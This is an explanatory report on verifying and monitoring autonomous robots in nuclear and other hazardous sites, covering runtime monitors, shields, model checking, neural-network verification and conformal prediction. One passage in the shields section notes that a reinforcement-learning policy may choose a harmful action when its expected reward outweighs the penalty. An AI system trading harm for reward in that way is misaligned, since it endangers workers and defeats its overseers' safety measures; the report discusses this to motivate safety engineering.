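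An error margin can't help with an object that the sensor misses. Suppose a drum wrapped in clear plastic is 0.5 m ahead, with a wall 3 m behind it, and the sensor detects only the wall. The monitor calculates a limit of 1.6 m/s, which is above the robot's top speed, so it allows full speed. The robot then hits the drum, even though every calculation was correct. The guarantee holds only if the monitor has the correct position of the nearest object.

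In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the surroundings a monitor can miss. Their filter uses a map that divides the floor into cells and marks each as occupied or free. They compared this map with overhead video. When they marked only the cells where the sensor had detected something, the map showed 47% of the occupied cells in a still scene and 11% when a ball was rolling through it. Their method also fills gaps between nearby detections and keeps recent ones, which raised the figures to 100% and 98%.

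Tests of the whole system used a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with balls rolling at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s. The results suggest that a monitor can work fast enough on a walking robot for the robot to avoid moving objects. But the formal guarantee assumes that the robot follows its speed commands accurately, which is hard for a robot that might slip. A large ball in a laboratory is also easier to detect than a thin cable in a store.

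Derajić tested his networks as barrier functions on a real ground robot. With the filter, the robot completed all ten runs. The best planner without a filter completed seven, and planners that used only distances completed at most four. The comparison is encouraging, but ten runs are very few. A robot that failed one run in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. Derajić's filter also doesn't guarantee safety while the barrier value is negative, which means the robot is already in danger.

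### Shields for learned behaviour

A shield is a monitor that makes harmful actions unavailable to a learned policy, a program that has learned from experience which action to take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where the policy is rewarded for good results, developers can also discourage harm by reducing the reward when it occurs. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safety in operation, because the policy may still choose a harmful action if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

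Shields can deal with dangers other than collisions. Suppose the example robot is 40 m from its charger and has enough charge to travel 41 m. Its policy selects a move 1 m further away to inspect another drum. The robot would then be 41 m from the charger with enough charge to travel only 40 m. The move itself is harmless, but the shield blocks it because the robot could no longer get back. For a small set of places and battery levels, a developer can calculate all the permitted moves in advance, and an assessor can check the list.

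A shield is harder to build when a policy controls continuous movements near moving objects. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests one on a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, and raised the share in which the robot finished its task safely from 29% to 50%. The robot completed about as many tasks overall with the shield as without it, so there is no clear sign that it became safer by doing less.

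A collision in more than a quarter of episodes would still be unacceptable in a nuclear store. If only recorded contact between the robot and a hazard is counted, the rate fell from 54% to 13%, which is still far from a guarantee. Anyone buying a robot with a "shield" should therefore ask what the developer has proved about the shield, and under which assumptions.

### The problem of the safe state

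A monitor can only protect people if it can switch the robot to a safe state, one in which the robot can remain without causing harm. A wheeled robot can often just stand still. A legged robot has to sit down before its motors lose power, or it will fall. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in a holding circle. For a spacecraft, they suggest an orbit that stays clear of other objects.

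A more active fallback needs more of the robot to keep working. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine-inspection drone that may lose its signal underground, where there is no GPS. If it does, it retraces its path and lands where it started. This requires working motors, a record of the path and enough charge, whereas a simple relay can stop a wheeled robot. The monitor therefore has to start the drone's return before the battery runs low, rather than wait until something fails.

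Standing still in an aisle stops being safe when the evacuation alarm sounds. If the site has waiting bays every 20 m, the monitor could let the example robot enter only stretches from which it can reach a bay. But at a careful 0.3 m/s, the robot may need 33 s to travel the 10 m to the nearest one. Rescuers running at 2 m/s would cover more than 60 m in that time. Unless the alarm sounds well before they arrive, they will probably find the robot still in the aisle. Building the bays closer together may help more than improving the monitor.

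Some tasks have no safe state. Suppose a robot arm is moving an open container of radioactive powder between two benches, with nothing underneath. If the gripper begins to slip, stopping will not help, and moving faster may spill the powder. Because no safe action exists for a monitor to select, the developer has to change the task, perhaps by closing the container first or putting a tray under the whole route so that the arm can set the container down anywhere.

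Two safety rules can also conflict and leave the robot with no permitted action. Suppose a worker 2.3 m in front of the example robot is walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. The same barrier rule allows the distance to shrink at no more than 1 m/s, so the robot must reverse at 0.5 m/s or faster. But a drum is 0.7 m behind it, so the rule also limits reversing to 0.2 m/s, and no speed satisfies both conditions.

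Hobbs and colleagues describe handling such conflicts by dealing with the most critical danger first. An aircraft might pull up to avoid the ground even if this takes it across a forbidden boundary. Developers can instead design the monitors together so that they search for a response that satisfies all the rules, but this costs more and takes longer. In the aisle, the developer might decide that the robot should stop, since the worker can see it and walk round it. The developer could then no longer guarantee a gap of 0.3 m, but could still guarantee that the robot is not moving when it touches a person.

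### Monitors that depend on the same perception

A monitor cannot correct a mistake it shares with the planner. The strawberry-field robot of Adam and colleagues has a separate safety controller. If an untrained person is in the middle one of three distance zones, the controller must stop the robot and turn off the ultraviolet lamp, but for a trained person there it only has to sound an alert and slow the robot. A camera-based neural network identifies who is there, with 94% accuracy in indoor tests. If the network mistakes an untrained visitor for a trained worker, the controller will follow its rules and leave the lamp on.

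Some newer filters rely entirely on learned perception. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a wheeled robot with a single forward-facing camera. In simulation, a conventional barrier filter acts as a teacher, using the true positions of obstacles and a slightly outdated estimate of a person's motion. A neural network learns to copy the teacher's corrections from three recent images, the robot's speed and the planner's command. On the real robot, each decision takes 9.2 milliseconds, and the filter reduced collisions, but more runs timed out.

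This is useful where a robot has no room for other sensors, but the network only imitates a barrier filter. Nothing on the real robot checks that a command satisfies the barrier rule, so the rule's guarantee does not apply. Yoo and colleagues also say that the teacher's margin for uncertain human movement is not a probabilistic guarantee. The teacher accounts for a person only if the camera could have seen them in one of the three images, so somebody stepping out from behind a rack might get no protection until they are close.

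As with a hardware guard, a separate sensor that works differently reduces this dependence. A laser scanner can measure that something is 2 m away without recognising it, so the monitor can brake for a crouching worker even if the planner's network has classified the worker as a drum. However, the monitor then has to treat everything as if it were a person, so it will slow the robot beside every drum and may not let the robot pass one in a narrow aisle.

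### Harm that has no location

All three methods work best when the harm can be described as a state to avoid, such as being too close to a wall or too far from the charger. Many harms on a hazardous site do not fit this description. A waste sorter can put an item into the wrong container without hitting anything, and the inspection robot can drive perfectly while overlooking a corroded drum.

Sometimes the developer can express the harm as a rule about events. For example, a monitor could enforce the glovebox team's rule about having the right tool by blocking the grasp until a sensor confirms it. It can also raise an alarm if the robot has not photographed a drum for eight days. In the space-debris project in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the requirements included the quality of the sensor data and the force of the grip. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately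 introduced, both in simulation and on the physical testbed. But a monitor that reports too much force after the gripper has closed may be too late to prevent the damage.

Rules of this kind don't check the robot's judgement. The monitor can confirm that the inspection robot photographed the drum on time, from the right place and in focus, but it would have to recognise corrosion to confirm that the drum is sound. Adelard observes that if conventional software could always work out the correct answer, the developer would use it instead of AI. The monitor would therefore probably need a second neural network, which might miss the same rust in the same lighting.

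## Proving properties of the decision-making program

A runtime monitor checks a robot's commands one at a time while the robot works. If the decision-making program consists of explicit rules written by people, a developer can also examine it before the robot moves, and can sometimes prove that it responds correctly in every situation the rules distinguish. The same method works on the monitor, which needs checking just as much.

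Developers often call a robot "verified" after such a proof. How much that word is worth depends on exactly what they proved.

### How model checking works

Model checking is an automated search through everything a program could do. The tool treats the program as a set of states, which are snapshots of everything the program keeps track of, and transitions, which are steps between them. The developer supplies a property that should hold, and the tool follows every transition from the starting state until it finds no new states. It then either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates it.

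Dennis gives a small example in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A robot is programmed to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. (A "belief" is information the program has stored, which may be wrong.) The developer wants to prove that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The robot can hold both beliefs, either one, or neither, so there are only four cases to check.

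| What the robot believes | If the stopping rule has priority | If the path rule has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | Neither rule applies | Neither rule applies |
| Obstacle, no path | Stops | Stops |
| Path, no obstacle | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path |

If the programmer gave the path rule priority, the tool would return the last row as a counterexample. Testing the robot with an obstacle and then with a path, but never with both together, would miss the mistake. According to Dennis, the method typically finds errors like this, where the programmer has not specified the right behaviour for several things happening at once.

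Most useful properties concern what happens over time, so engineers write them in temporal logic. G p means p is true now and always will be, and F p means p is true now or at some later point. For example, G(alarm → F in_bay) means whenever the evacuation alarm sounds, the robot will eventually be in a waiting bay.

A counterexample to an "eventually" property, such as "the robot eventually reaches the bay", is a loop in which the event never happens. For example, the robot might keep requesting a route to the bay and receiving one blocked by a drum. A model checker can find such a loop by detecting that the program has returned to an earlier state and can repeat the same steps indefinitely. Watching the robot could not establish this, because it might still reach the bay later.

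### Why explicit rules suit the method

Dennis works with programs called belief-desire-intention agents. Each has a list of beliefs, a list of goals and a set of plans for acting on them. The agent rarely uses exact sensor readings. Other software turns them into yes-or-no facts, such as whether there is an obstacle, so the agent may have only a few hundred states even though the robot could be in infinitely many positions.

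One case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* covers Care-O-bot, a household assistant whose high-level rules control groups of simple actions such as moving and speaking. Researchers model-checked those rules and helped users check behaviours they had added themselves.

The main limit on model checking is the number of states. Each extra yes-or-no belief can double that number, so ten beliefs give up to 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. A single 32-bit whole number can take over four billion values. The usual remedy is to distinguish only the ranges of values that affect the property being checked. INESC TEC's *Verification of system-wide safety properties of ROS applications* also takes this approach. If the example robot's program checks only whether the battery is above 30%, the tool needs two battery values instead of a hundred.

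The tool's user must also specify which beliefs the robot could acquire, and in what order. Dennis prefers to supply them at random, which assumes very little about the world but produces many states. For a car's cruise control with four such beliefs, the tool had to try all 16 combinations every time the car acted. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. When Dennis added the assumptions that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, the proof took eight minutes and covered 1,677 states.

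But assumptions like these can hide a fault. The researchers deliberately removed the original program's ability to override a driver who tried to accelerate unsafely. The weakened program still passed the check with the assumptions, because they ruled out such a driver, but it failed when the inputs were random. Dennis's remedy is to generate a runtime monitor from the same written assumptions. In a motorway simulation, the monitor gave a warning when the driver broke them. The developer of the example robot could similarly assume that nobody enters the store during a patrol, as long as a door switch checks this.

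Dinh and Holvoet observe in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions* that most work on verifying agents either leaves out the operating environment or covers only one type of environment. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of assumptions about the environment along with the verification result.

### Safe-ROS

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) applied model checking to a robot much like the example one, a four-wheeled commercial Scout Mini with a lidar. Its job is to inspect a nuclear site. Its programs communicate through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which despite its name is middleware, software that carries messages between other programs.

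The robot is driven by standard ROS navigation software, which nobody has verified. Because the software works with probabilities and noisy readings, it occasionally produces an unsafe movement. Benjumea and colleagues therefore added a small safety system to oversee it. One requirement from an earlier hazard analysis was that the robot keep a safe distance from obstacles. They made this specific by requiring the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

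1. A Java program reads each lidar scan and finds the shortest distance in it. If that is less than 5 cm, the program gives the agent the belief "too_close".
2. The agent has a single rule. When it acquires the belief "too_close", it sends a stop request and then adds the belief "stopped".
3. A Python program called the interceptor receives every motion command from the navigation software. It normally passes them on to the motors, but after a stop request it sends a speed of zero instead.

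The requirement changed as the team turned it into something a tool could check. *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots*, a poster by Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell (2025), presents the versions. The English requirement contains the word "immediately", but the formula, G(too_close → F stopped), only requires the robot to stop eventually. The version the team gave to the model checker requires that whenever the agent *believes* it is too close, it eventually *believes* it has stopped.

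The model checker confirmed this last version. It examined the agent program itself rather than a simplified copy that might differ from it, which is a strength of the result. But the result is modest, since anybody can see what a one-rule program does by reading it. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job. They chose the agent because they want it to do things that a cut-off can't, such as guiding the robot back to a door, and an assessor would learn much more from a proof about a program of that kind.

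### A separate proof for the interceptor

A correct stop request is useless if the navigation software can override it, so Benjumea and colleagues also checked the interceptor. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. The programmer states what must be true when each part of a program finishes, and the tool turns these statements into logical formulas that an automated solver tries to prove. This method, called deductive proof, reasons about all possible inputs together instead of visiting states one by one, so large numbers are less of a problem.

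The team proved that the interceptor outputs zero speed if somebody has requested a stop, whatever the navigation software commands, and otherwise passes on the original command unchanged. The second property matters because an interceptor that always output zero speed would satisfy the first but leave the robot useless.

The robot runs the Python program, but the team proved the properties of a 25-line Dafny model that they wrote to represent the program's logic. The proof won't reveal errors in the Python that are absent from the model.

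The model also leaves open whether a stop request would work if the navigation software froze. In the printed version, a stop request only sets a marker, and the zero-speed command goes out when the next motion command arrives. If no more motion commands came, the model would never send the zero-speed command. The robot's motors might then stop by themselves or continue at the last speed they received, and an assessor would have to find out which.

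The model also doesn't specify when the robot may start again. Benjumea and colleagues say the real interceptor lets the robot move once stop requests cease, but in the model only a new message can clear the marker. Restarting needs its own rule, because by then somebody may be kneeling beside the robot to free it. Layne's accident records include the death of a worker killed by an automatic forklift that restarted.

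### Trying it in simulation and in the laboratory

Benjumea and colleagues first tested the robot in a simulated nuclear waste store, where it had to visit three inspection points and return. The navigation software steered it too close to objects so often that the team had to adjust the software's settings. The safety system still stopped the robot several times afterwards. The team sees this as a sign that the robot needs the safety system, which seems fair, but it also suggests that the navigation software isn't very good.

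Benjumea and colleagues then ran the real robot around cones and barrels in a laboratory. They moved some of these from their mapped positions before the run and others during it. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. They do not give the number of trials, so the result can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It also doesn't show how often the lidar failed to detect an obstacle.

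The simulation and the laboratory tests also used different environments. A project outline from the University of Manchester proposes simulating the laboratory itself for the same study. Without such a simulation, it is hard to tell whether a difference between simulated and real behaviour comes from the robot or its environment.

### What the proofs leave out

The formula G(too_close → F stopped) sets no deadline for stopping. A robot that detects a drum 5 cm away, drives into it, pushes it across the store and stops an hour later still satisfies the formula. No test could show a violation, because a robot that is still moving might stop later. For the example robot, which can stop within 5 cm only if it is travelling at about 0.17 m/s or slower, a useful requirement would be that it is stationary within 0.4 s of detecting the obstacle.

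Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which comes from their model checker. Other tools can handle time. Klauck (2025), for example, lists a requirement that a vacuum-cleaning robot near its dock finish docking within five seconds. Dennis describes a study of vehicle convoys that used one tool to check the agents' rules and another to check the timing with simplified versions of the agents. The researchers then proved that they could combine the two results. Benjumea and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work.

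The formula is also about the agent's beliefs. The agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it sends its stop request, without checking the wheels. The property would therefore hold even if the motor controller were unplugged and the robot were rolling down a slope. A better design would add the belief only when a wheel sensor reads zero. The proof would then fail unless the developer also assumed that the robot slows down when told to. This would make the assumption explicit, so that somebody could measure how often it holds.

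The belief "too_close" can also be wrong. The printed Java code compares the shortest lidar reading with 5 cm, but a lidar measures distance from itself, not from the edge of the robot. If the example robot's lidar were 20 cm behind its bumper, an object touching the bumper would give a reading of 20 cm and not trigger a stop. The laboratory robot did stop, so another part of the code may correct for this. If no other code does, neither proof would detect the error.

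A property can also be true but worthless because the situation it covers never arises. Logicians call such a property vacuously true. For example, "Every drum in this store is sound" is vacuously true of an empty store. Likewise, G(too_close → F stopped) is vacuously true if the agent never believes that it is too close during the check, so even an agent with no rules would pass.

During model checking of Safe-ROS, a small program replaces the robot's surroundings and supplies the agent's beliefs at random. The version printed by Benjumea and colleagues supplies "stopped" or nothing, but never "too_close", and the agent's rule does not create that belief either. The listing alone does not establish whether the result is vacuous, because they label it a snippet and the complete program may supply "too_close" elsewhere.

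An assessor who has the complete code can check whether the original result is vacuous by using the model checker to try to prove that the agent never believes it is too close. This proof should fail, and the counterexample will be a run in which the danger arises. If the proof succeeds, the original result is vacuous. Another test is to delete the agent's only rule and repeat the original check. If the property still holds, the check was not testing the rule.

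Everything outside the two programs needs other kinds of evidence. Benjumea and colleagues did not verify the lidar, the ROS middleware or the operating system, and their proofs do not account for delayed messages or faulty motors. The safety system also shares its lidar and computer with the navigation software, so it is a runtime monitor rather than a guard, although the team intends to separate the two eventually. A certified operating system, or a safety program that runs without an operating system, would deal with part of the problem.

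The site's operator or its regulator would have to accept the proof tools before anyone could rely on them in a real store. The tools are research software. One small sign of this is that the model checker requires Java 8, first released in 2014, and does not work with later versions (Dennis, 2024, *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024*).

### Adding probabilities

Safe-ROS gives yes-or-no answers. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, also calculate how likely an unwanted event is. Their example is a robot that visits four points in a nuclear store in a fixed order and measures the radiation at each. Its safety controller has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot travels at full speed. Above a first radiation threshold, the controller switches to Caution mode and slows the robot. Above a second threshold, it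 switches to Emergency Retrieval mode, in which the robot halts and waits for recovery.

The team first checked the controller's logic without probabilities. They drew it as a state diagram in the modelling language RoboChart, and software translated the diagram into a form that the model checker FDR4 could search. Their requirements include visiting the points in order, ignoring operators' commands outside Patrol mode, and staying in Emergency Retrieval mode until the mission ends. The results they published cover 209 states and confirm that the controller never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same inputs.

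Another check tests whether each radiation reading leads to the right speed (full, slow or zero), but it detects only forbidden sequences of events. A controller that froze after a critical reading would pass, because it would produce no forbidden sequence. The evidence must therefore include the result that the controller never gets stuck.

None of this shows that the requirements are sensible. For example, Emergency Retrieval mode leaves the robot wherever it found the critical radiation, and a person may have to go there to fetch it. The model checker can prove that the robot stays there as required, but whether it should back away first is a question for validation.

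For the second part, the team used PRISM, a model checker in which every transition has a probability. PRISM can calculate how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden zone, to finish within five steps, or to let its battery fall below a safe level. It can also calculate averages, such as the expected time in Caution mode. These calculations require a probability for each chance event. Abeywickrama and colleagues assume a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, and an 8% chance of warning-level radiation and a 2% chance of critical radiation at each new point. They give no source for these figures.

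If the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, its chance of entering one during a four-move patrol is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The model's exact figure is slightly lower because critical radiation ends some patrols early. At two patrols a day, the robot would enter a forbidden zone more than twice a month. If the chance on each move were 0.1% instead, it would do so about three times a year. PRISM would calculate either result with the same precision, so the developer has to measure the chance on each move, for instance by recording navigation errors over many patrols of the actual store.

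Even with invented inputs, the method can reveal a poor design. In the printed model, the battery starts at 100%, each full-speed move uses 20%, and the minimum safe level is 30%. A robot that completes all four moves at full speed finishes with 20%, below the minimum, yet the patrol still counts as a success. A developer who checked only the probability of success would miss this, but the team's list of properties also includes the chance that the battery falls below the minimum, which would expose the problem.

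Probabilistic formulas are as easy to get wrong as non-probabilistic ones. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval mode. But the printed formula, P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 & sw = 2)], means that the robot is certain to meet critical radiation at some point while in that mode. At a 2% chance per move, more than nine patrols in ten never meet critical radiation, so the formula is false even for a perfect controller. To match the description, the formula would need the same form as the one in Safe-ROS, with critical radiation as the trigger and the change of mode as the response. That version would be vacuously true if critical radiation never occurred.

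### Questions to ask about a "verified" robot

Someone who has to judge such a claim can ask the developer these questions.

- **What did the tool examine?** It may have been the program that runs on the robot, or a model that somebody wrote by hand. If it was a model, ask how the developer keeps the two the same after an update.
- **What is the exact property?** Ask for the formula and a translation into plain English by someone who did not write it. Compare this with the original safety requirement, word by word.
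- **Is there a deadline?** If the property says only "eventually", ask what evidence shows that the robot acts in time.
- **Is it about the world or the program's beliefs?** For each belief, ask which sensor supports it and how often that sensor is wrong.
- **Can the danger occur in the check?** Ask for a run in which it does, and for proof that the check fails when the developer removes the protection.
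- **What did the developer assume about the surroundings?** Ask what will detect a broken assumption while the robot is working, and what the robot will do then.
- **Where do the probabilities come from?** Ask how the answer changes if each is ten times higher.
- **Which parts of the robot did nobody verify?** The list will usually include the sensors, the motors, the operating system and any neural networks, and each needs evidence of another kind.

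## Assessing the neural networks that see and steer

A proof about the planner doesn't protect a crouching worker if the camera software reports a drum there, because the planner would follow its rules and drive on. On many robots, a neural network produces that report, and another may choose the movements. Developers can't always use ordinary code instead. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that in various autonomous systems, only machine learning can do essential perception tasks.

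### Why the proofs for written rules do not carry over

An engineer can check a written rule against a requirement such as "stop when an obstacle is too close". Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for camera images, because it would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a person. Developers train a network on labelled examples because they can't write that down. Adelard, in its report for the nuclear regulator, names this lack of specified behaviour, together with opaque decisions, as a reason why hazard analysis of AI is very difficult.

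The training examples show what the network should do only for those particular images. Suppose that every worker in them stood upright and every low, yellow, rounded shape was a drum. The network may have learned to tell tall things from short ones. If so, it would do well in a test with more upright workers but label a technician in a yellow suit as a drum when she crouches to pick up a tool, a mistake that a trained person is less likely to make. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* describes a similar hazard in nuclear decommissioning, where a robot that misclassifies what it senses could damage vital infrastructure.

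### Following a range of images through the network

Engineers can still prove some things about a trained network. The main technique is bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network could produce for a range of inputs.

A typical neuron multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A very simple network might have one neuron, whose inputs are the brightness of two pixels, a and b, each from 0 for black to 1 for white. The neuron calculates 2a − 3b + 0.5, and the network labels the image "person" if the output is above zero. If a photograph of a worker has a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the total is 0.8, so the network labels it "person".

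Now suppose the brightness of each pixel can change by up to 0.1. The total is lowest when a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, which gives 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. It is highest when a is 0.7 and b is 0.2, which gives 1.3. Every image in the range therefore produces "person", and the tool has proved this without testing each one. If the brightness can change by up to 0.2, the lowest total is −0.2, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.5. That image is a counterexample, because the network no longer produces "person".

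In a larger network, the tool passes the ranges from one layer of neurons to the next, and they tend to become too wide. Suppose two neurons output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. Better tools express each bound as a formula in the original pixels, so x − x cancels out.

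If the bounds still don't settle the question, the tool can split it into cases, such as one where a neuron's total is positive and one where it isn't. As in model checking, each split can double the number of cases, so the tool may run out of time before it finds an answer.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting into cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

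| Network | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same when between one and all of the 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified object detector (YOLO) | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the same object | 66 of 72 proved |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | The label stays the same when the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns very slightly | 93 of 100 proved, 6 disproved |
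| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label stays the same when every pixel changes slightly | None of 45 proved, 36 disproved |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance controllers | 13,000 parameters | The advice to turn stays within set rules for a range of flight conditions | 139 of 186 proved, 47 disproved |

The first row shows that size alone no longer rules out a proof, although in some of those 18 problems only one pixel can change. The camera movements are also tiny. A proof that allows 0.01 mm in either direction covers 0.02 mm of travel, so the developer of the example robot would need 50,000 such proofs to cover one metre of aisle, and these would apply only to the same object in the same lighting.

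A network can score well in tests and still mislabel a slightly altered image. Two of the three traffic-sign networks had recognised more than 95% of the German signs in their tests, yet the tool found small changes that altered the label in most of the problems.

Developers can train a network so that more of its answers are provable, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a tool proved that 66.0% would keep the correct label if each pixel changed by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, labelled only 57.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5%.

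Verification tools can be wrong. The competition recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. It recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 problems in one set, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. It got full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the set's designers had removed most images with counterexamples and warn that the set may not expose faulty tools. An assessor should therefore prefer proofs that a separate program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

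### A network can be robustly wrong

Most of these proofs about images concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer. Each proof covers only a small range around one image. If the network labels the crouching technician as a drum, a tool may well prove that it gives the same wrong label to every slightly brighter or darker version of the image. The robot may still hit her even though the network is robust.

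The site needs a network that recognises every person. No tool can prove that a network does this, because nobody has a formal definition of the images that show a person. A developer could prove robustness around 10,000 correctly labelled photographs, but an image of a worker half hidden by a ladder might not resemble any of them closely enough for the proof to apply. Dust on the lens or a failed lamp can also change the pixels by far more than the proof covers.

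One partial solution is to specify how large the network's errors may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that detectors such as YOLO come with no specification of their errors, and uses "perception contracts" to supply one. The method starts with a controller that would be safe with perfect perception, then corrects the network's output to keep the system safe despite the errors the contract permits. For the example robot, a contract might limit the error in camera-based distances to the 0.2 m that the barrier rule allowed for. Someone still has to measure the errors, and this margin doesn't help if the network fails to detect a person at all.

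Networks that steer can be easier to specify, because their inputs are often physical quantities. The aircraft controllers in the table take five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. A similar network on the example robot might take the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest object, and output a new speed. The developer could then use a tool to try to prove that the output is zero whenever the distance is less than 0.7 m. A proof would cover every speed and every distance below 0.7 m, but the guarantee would still depend on another part of the robot measuring the distance correctly.

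### Requirements for the data

For the rest, assessors have to rely on how the developers trained and tested the network. The most widely cited procedure for this in the safety literature used here is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes it as both a process and a set of safety-case patterns, which are reusable outlines for the argument. It has six stages:

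1. Establish how the network could contribute to the robot's hazards.
2. Write safety requirements for the network.
3. Collect data that reflect those requirements.
4. Train the network.
5. Verify the trained network against the requirements.
6. Install it in the robot and check that it still meets them there.

The second stage turns a vague aim into a measurable requirement. The example robot must start to respond when a person is 3.1 m away, assuming that the person walks towards it at 2 m/s. If its camera takes ten images a second, the gap closes by 0.3 m between images. The network could therefore be required to detect every visible person by the time they are 3.7 m away, and never to miss them in more than two images in a row. The robot would then respond in time even after two misses.

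*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) asks for evidence that the data are complete, robust, accurate and balanced. In the example, completeness means including people who crouch, lie down or stand behind a rack, in every type of protective suit and every lighting condition. Four postures, three suits, three lighting conditions and four distances already make 144 combinations, and 50 images of each would come to 7,200. Accuracy means that the labels are correct, so that no crouching worker is labelled as a drum. Balance means that rare cases appear often enough for the network to learn them.

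The developers also keep some data out of training, and independent testers use it to verify the network. If the network fails a requirement, the team goes back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the process to policies that learn by trial and error, and illustrates it with a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists other applications of such methods, including a system that brakes for pedestrians. These examples involve road or test vehicles, so they are limited evidence for a robot in a nuclear store.

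Developers can use AMLAS to show that they derived their requirements from real hazards and that the network met those requirements on suitable data, but not that they thought of every condition. For example, images from a clean, well-lit store are no evidence of how the network will perform after cutting work has filled the air with dust.

### Noticing unfamiliar images

A developer can add out-of-distribution detection, which is software that detects inputs unlike the network's training data, so that the robot slows down or stops when it encounters them. How much this helps depends on why the network is likely to fail.

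Hodge and colleagues distinguish three situations, using traffic signs as their example. A car developed for Europe may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operating domain; a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images; or a sign that was in the training data but the network never learned properly. In the nuclear store, the equivalents could be a forklift nobody expected, a rarely used protective suit and a crouching worker.

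The detector measures only whether an image is unfamiliar, not whether it has been misclassified. It has a reasonable chance of flagging the forklift and the suit, because they look different from most of the training images. It may miss the crouching worker, because similar images were in the training data.

Familiar objects can also look unfamiliar when conditions change. Hodge and colleagues describe the change from day to night, heavier rain or fog than the designers expected, blurred cameras, and loose sensor mountings that vibrate. Gradual damage is harder to detect than a sudden blackout because each image differs very little from the one before. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* gives the example of radiation slowly degrading a sensor, and suggests simulating the damage in software during laboratory tests. In service, the example robot could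 photograph a printed test card each time it returns to its charger, so that a simple program can measure the loss of contrast.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of familiar images and the camera takes ten images a second, it will raise 360 false alarms an hour. The developer could require several flagged images in a row before the robot stops, but consecutive images are so similar that a false alarm on one is often repeated on the next. Adelard's advice not to rely heavily on such software therefore seems sound.

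### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around each of the network's estimates, with a stated chance that the range contains the true value. It works with any network, because it uses only the errors the network has made on examples with known answers.

Suppose the network estimates the distance to a person. The developer sets a permitted error rate, α, of 1%, and proceeds as follows.

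1. Collect 999 images that played no part in training, and measure the true distance in each.
2. Calculate the network's error on every image and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply the number of images plus one by 1 − α, which gives 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, and take the 990th error. Suppose it is 0.4 m.
4. For each new image, report the estimated distance plus or minus 0.4 m.

If X is the new image, Y the true distance and C(X) the reported range, the guarantee is

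P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 99%. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. But it does assume that the new image resembles the old ones, in the strict sense that any ordering of the 1,000 images would have been equally likely. Dust, darkness or a radiation-damaged camera breaks this assumption. If dust doubles the errors, the robot will keep reporting ±0.4 m, and the range will contain the true distance less than 99% of the time.

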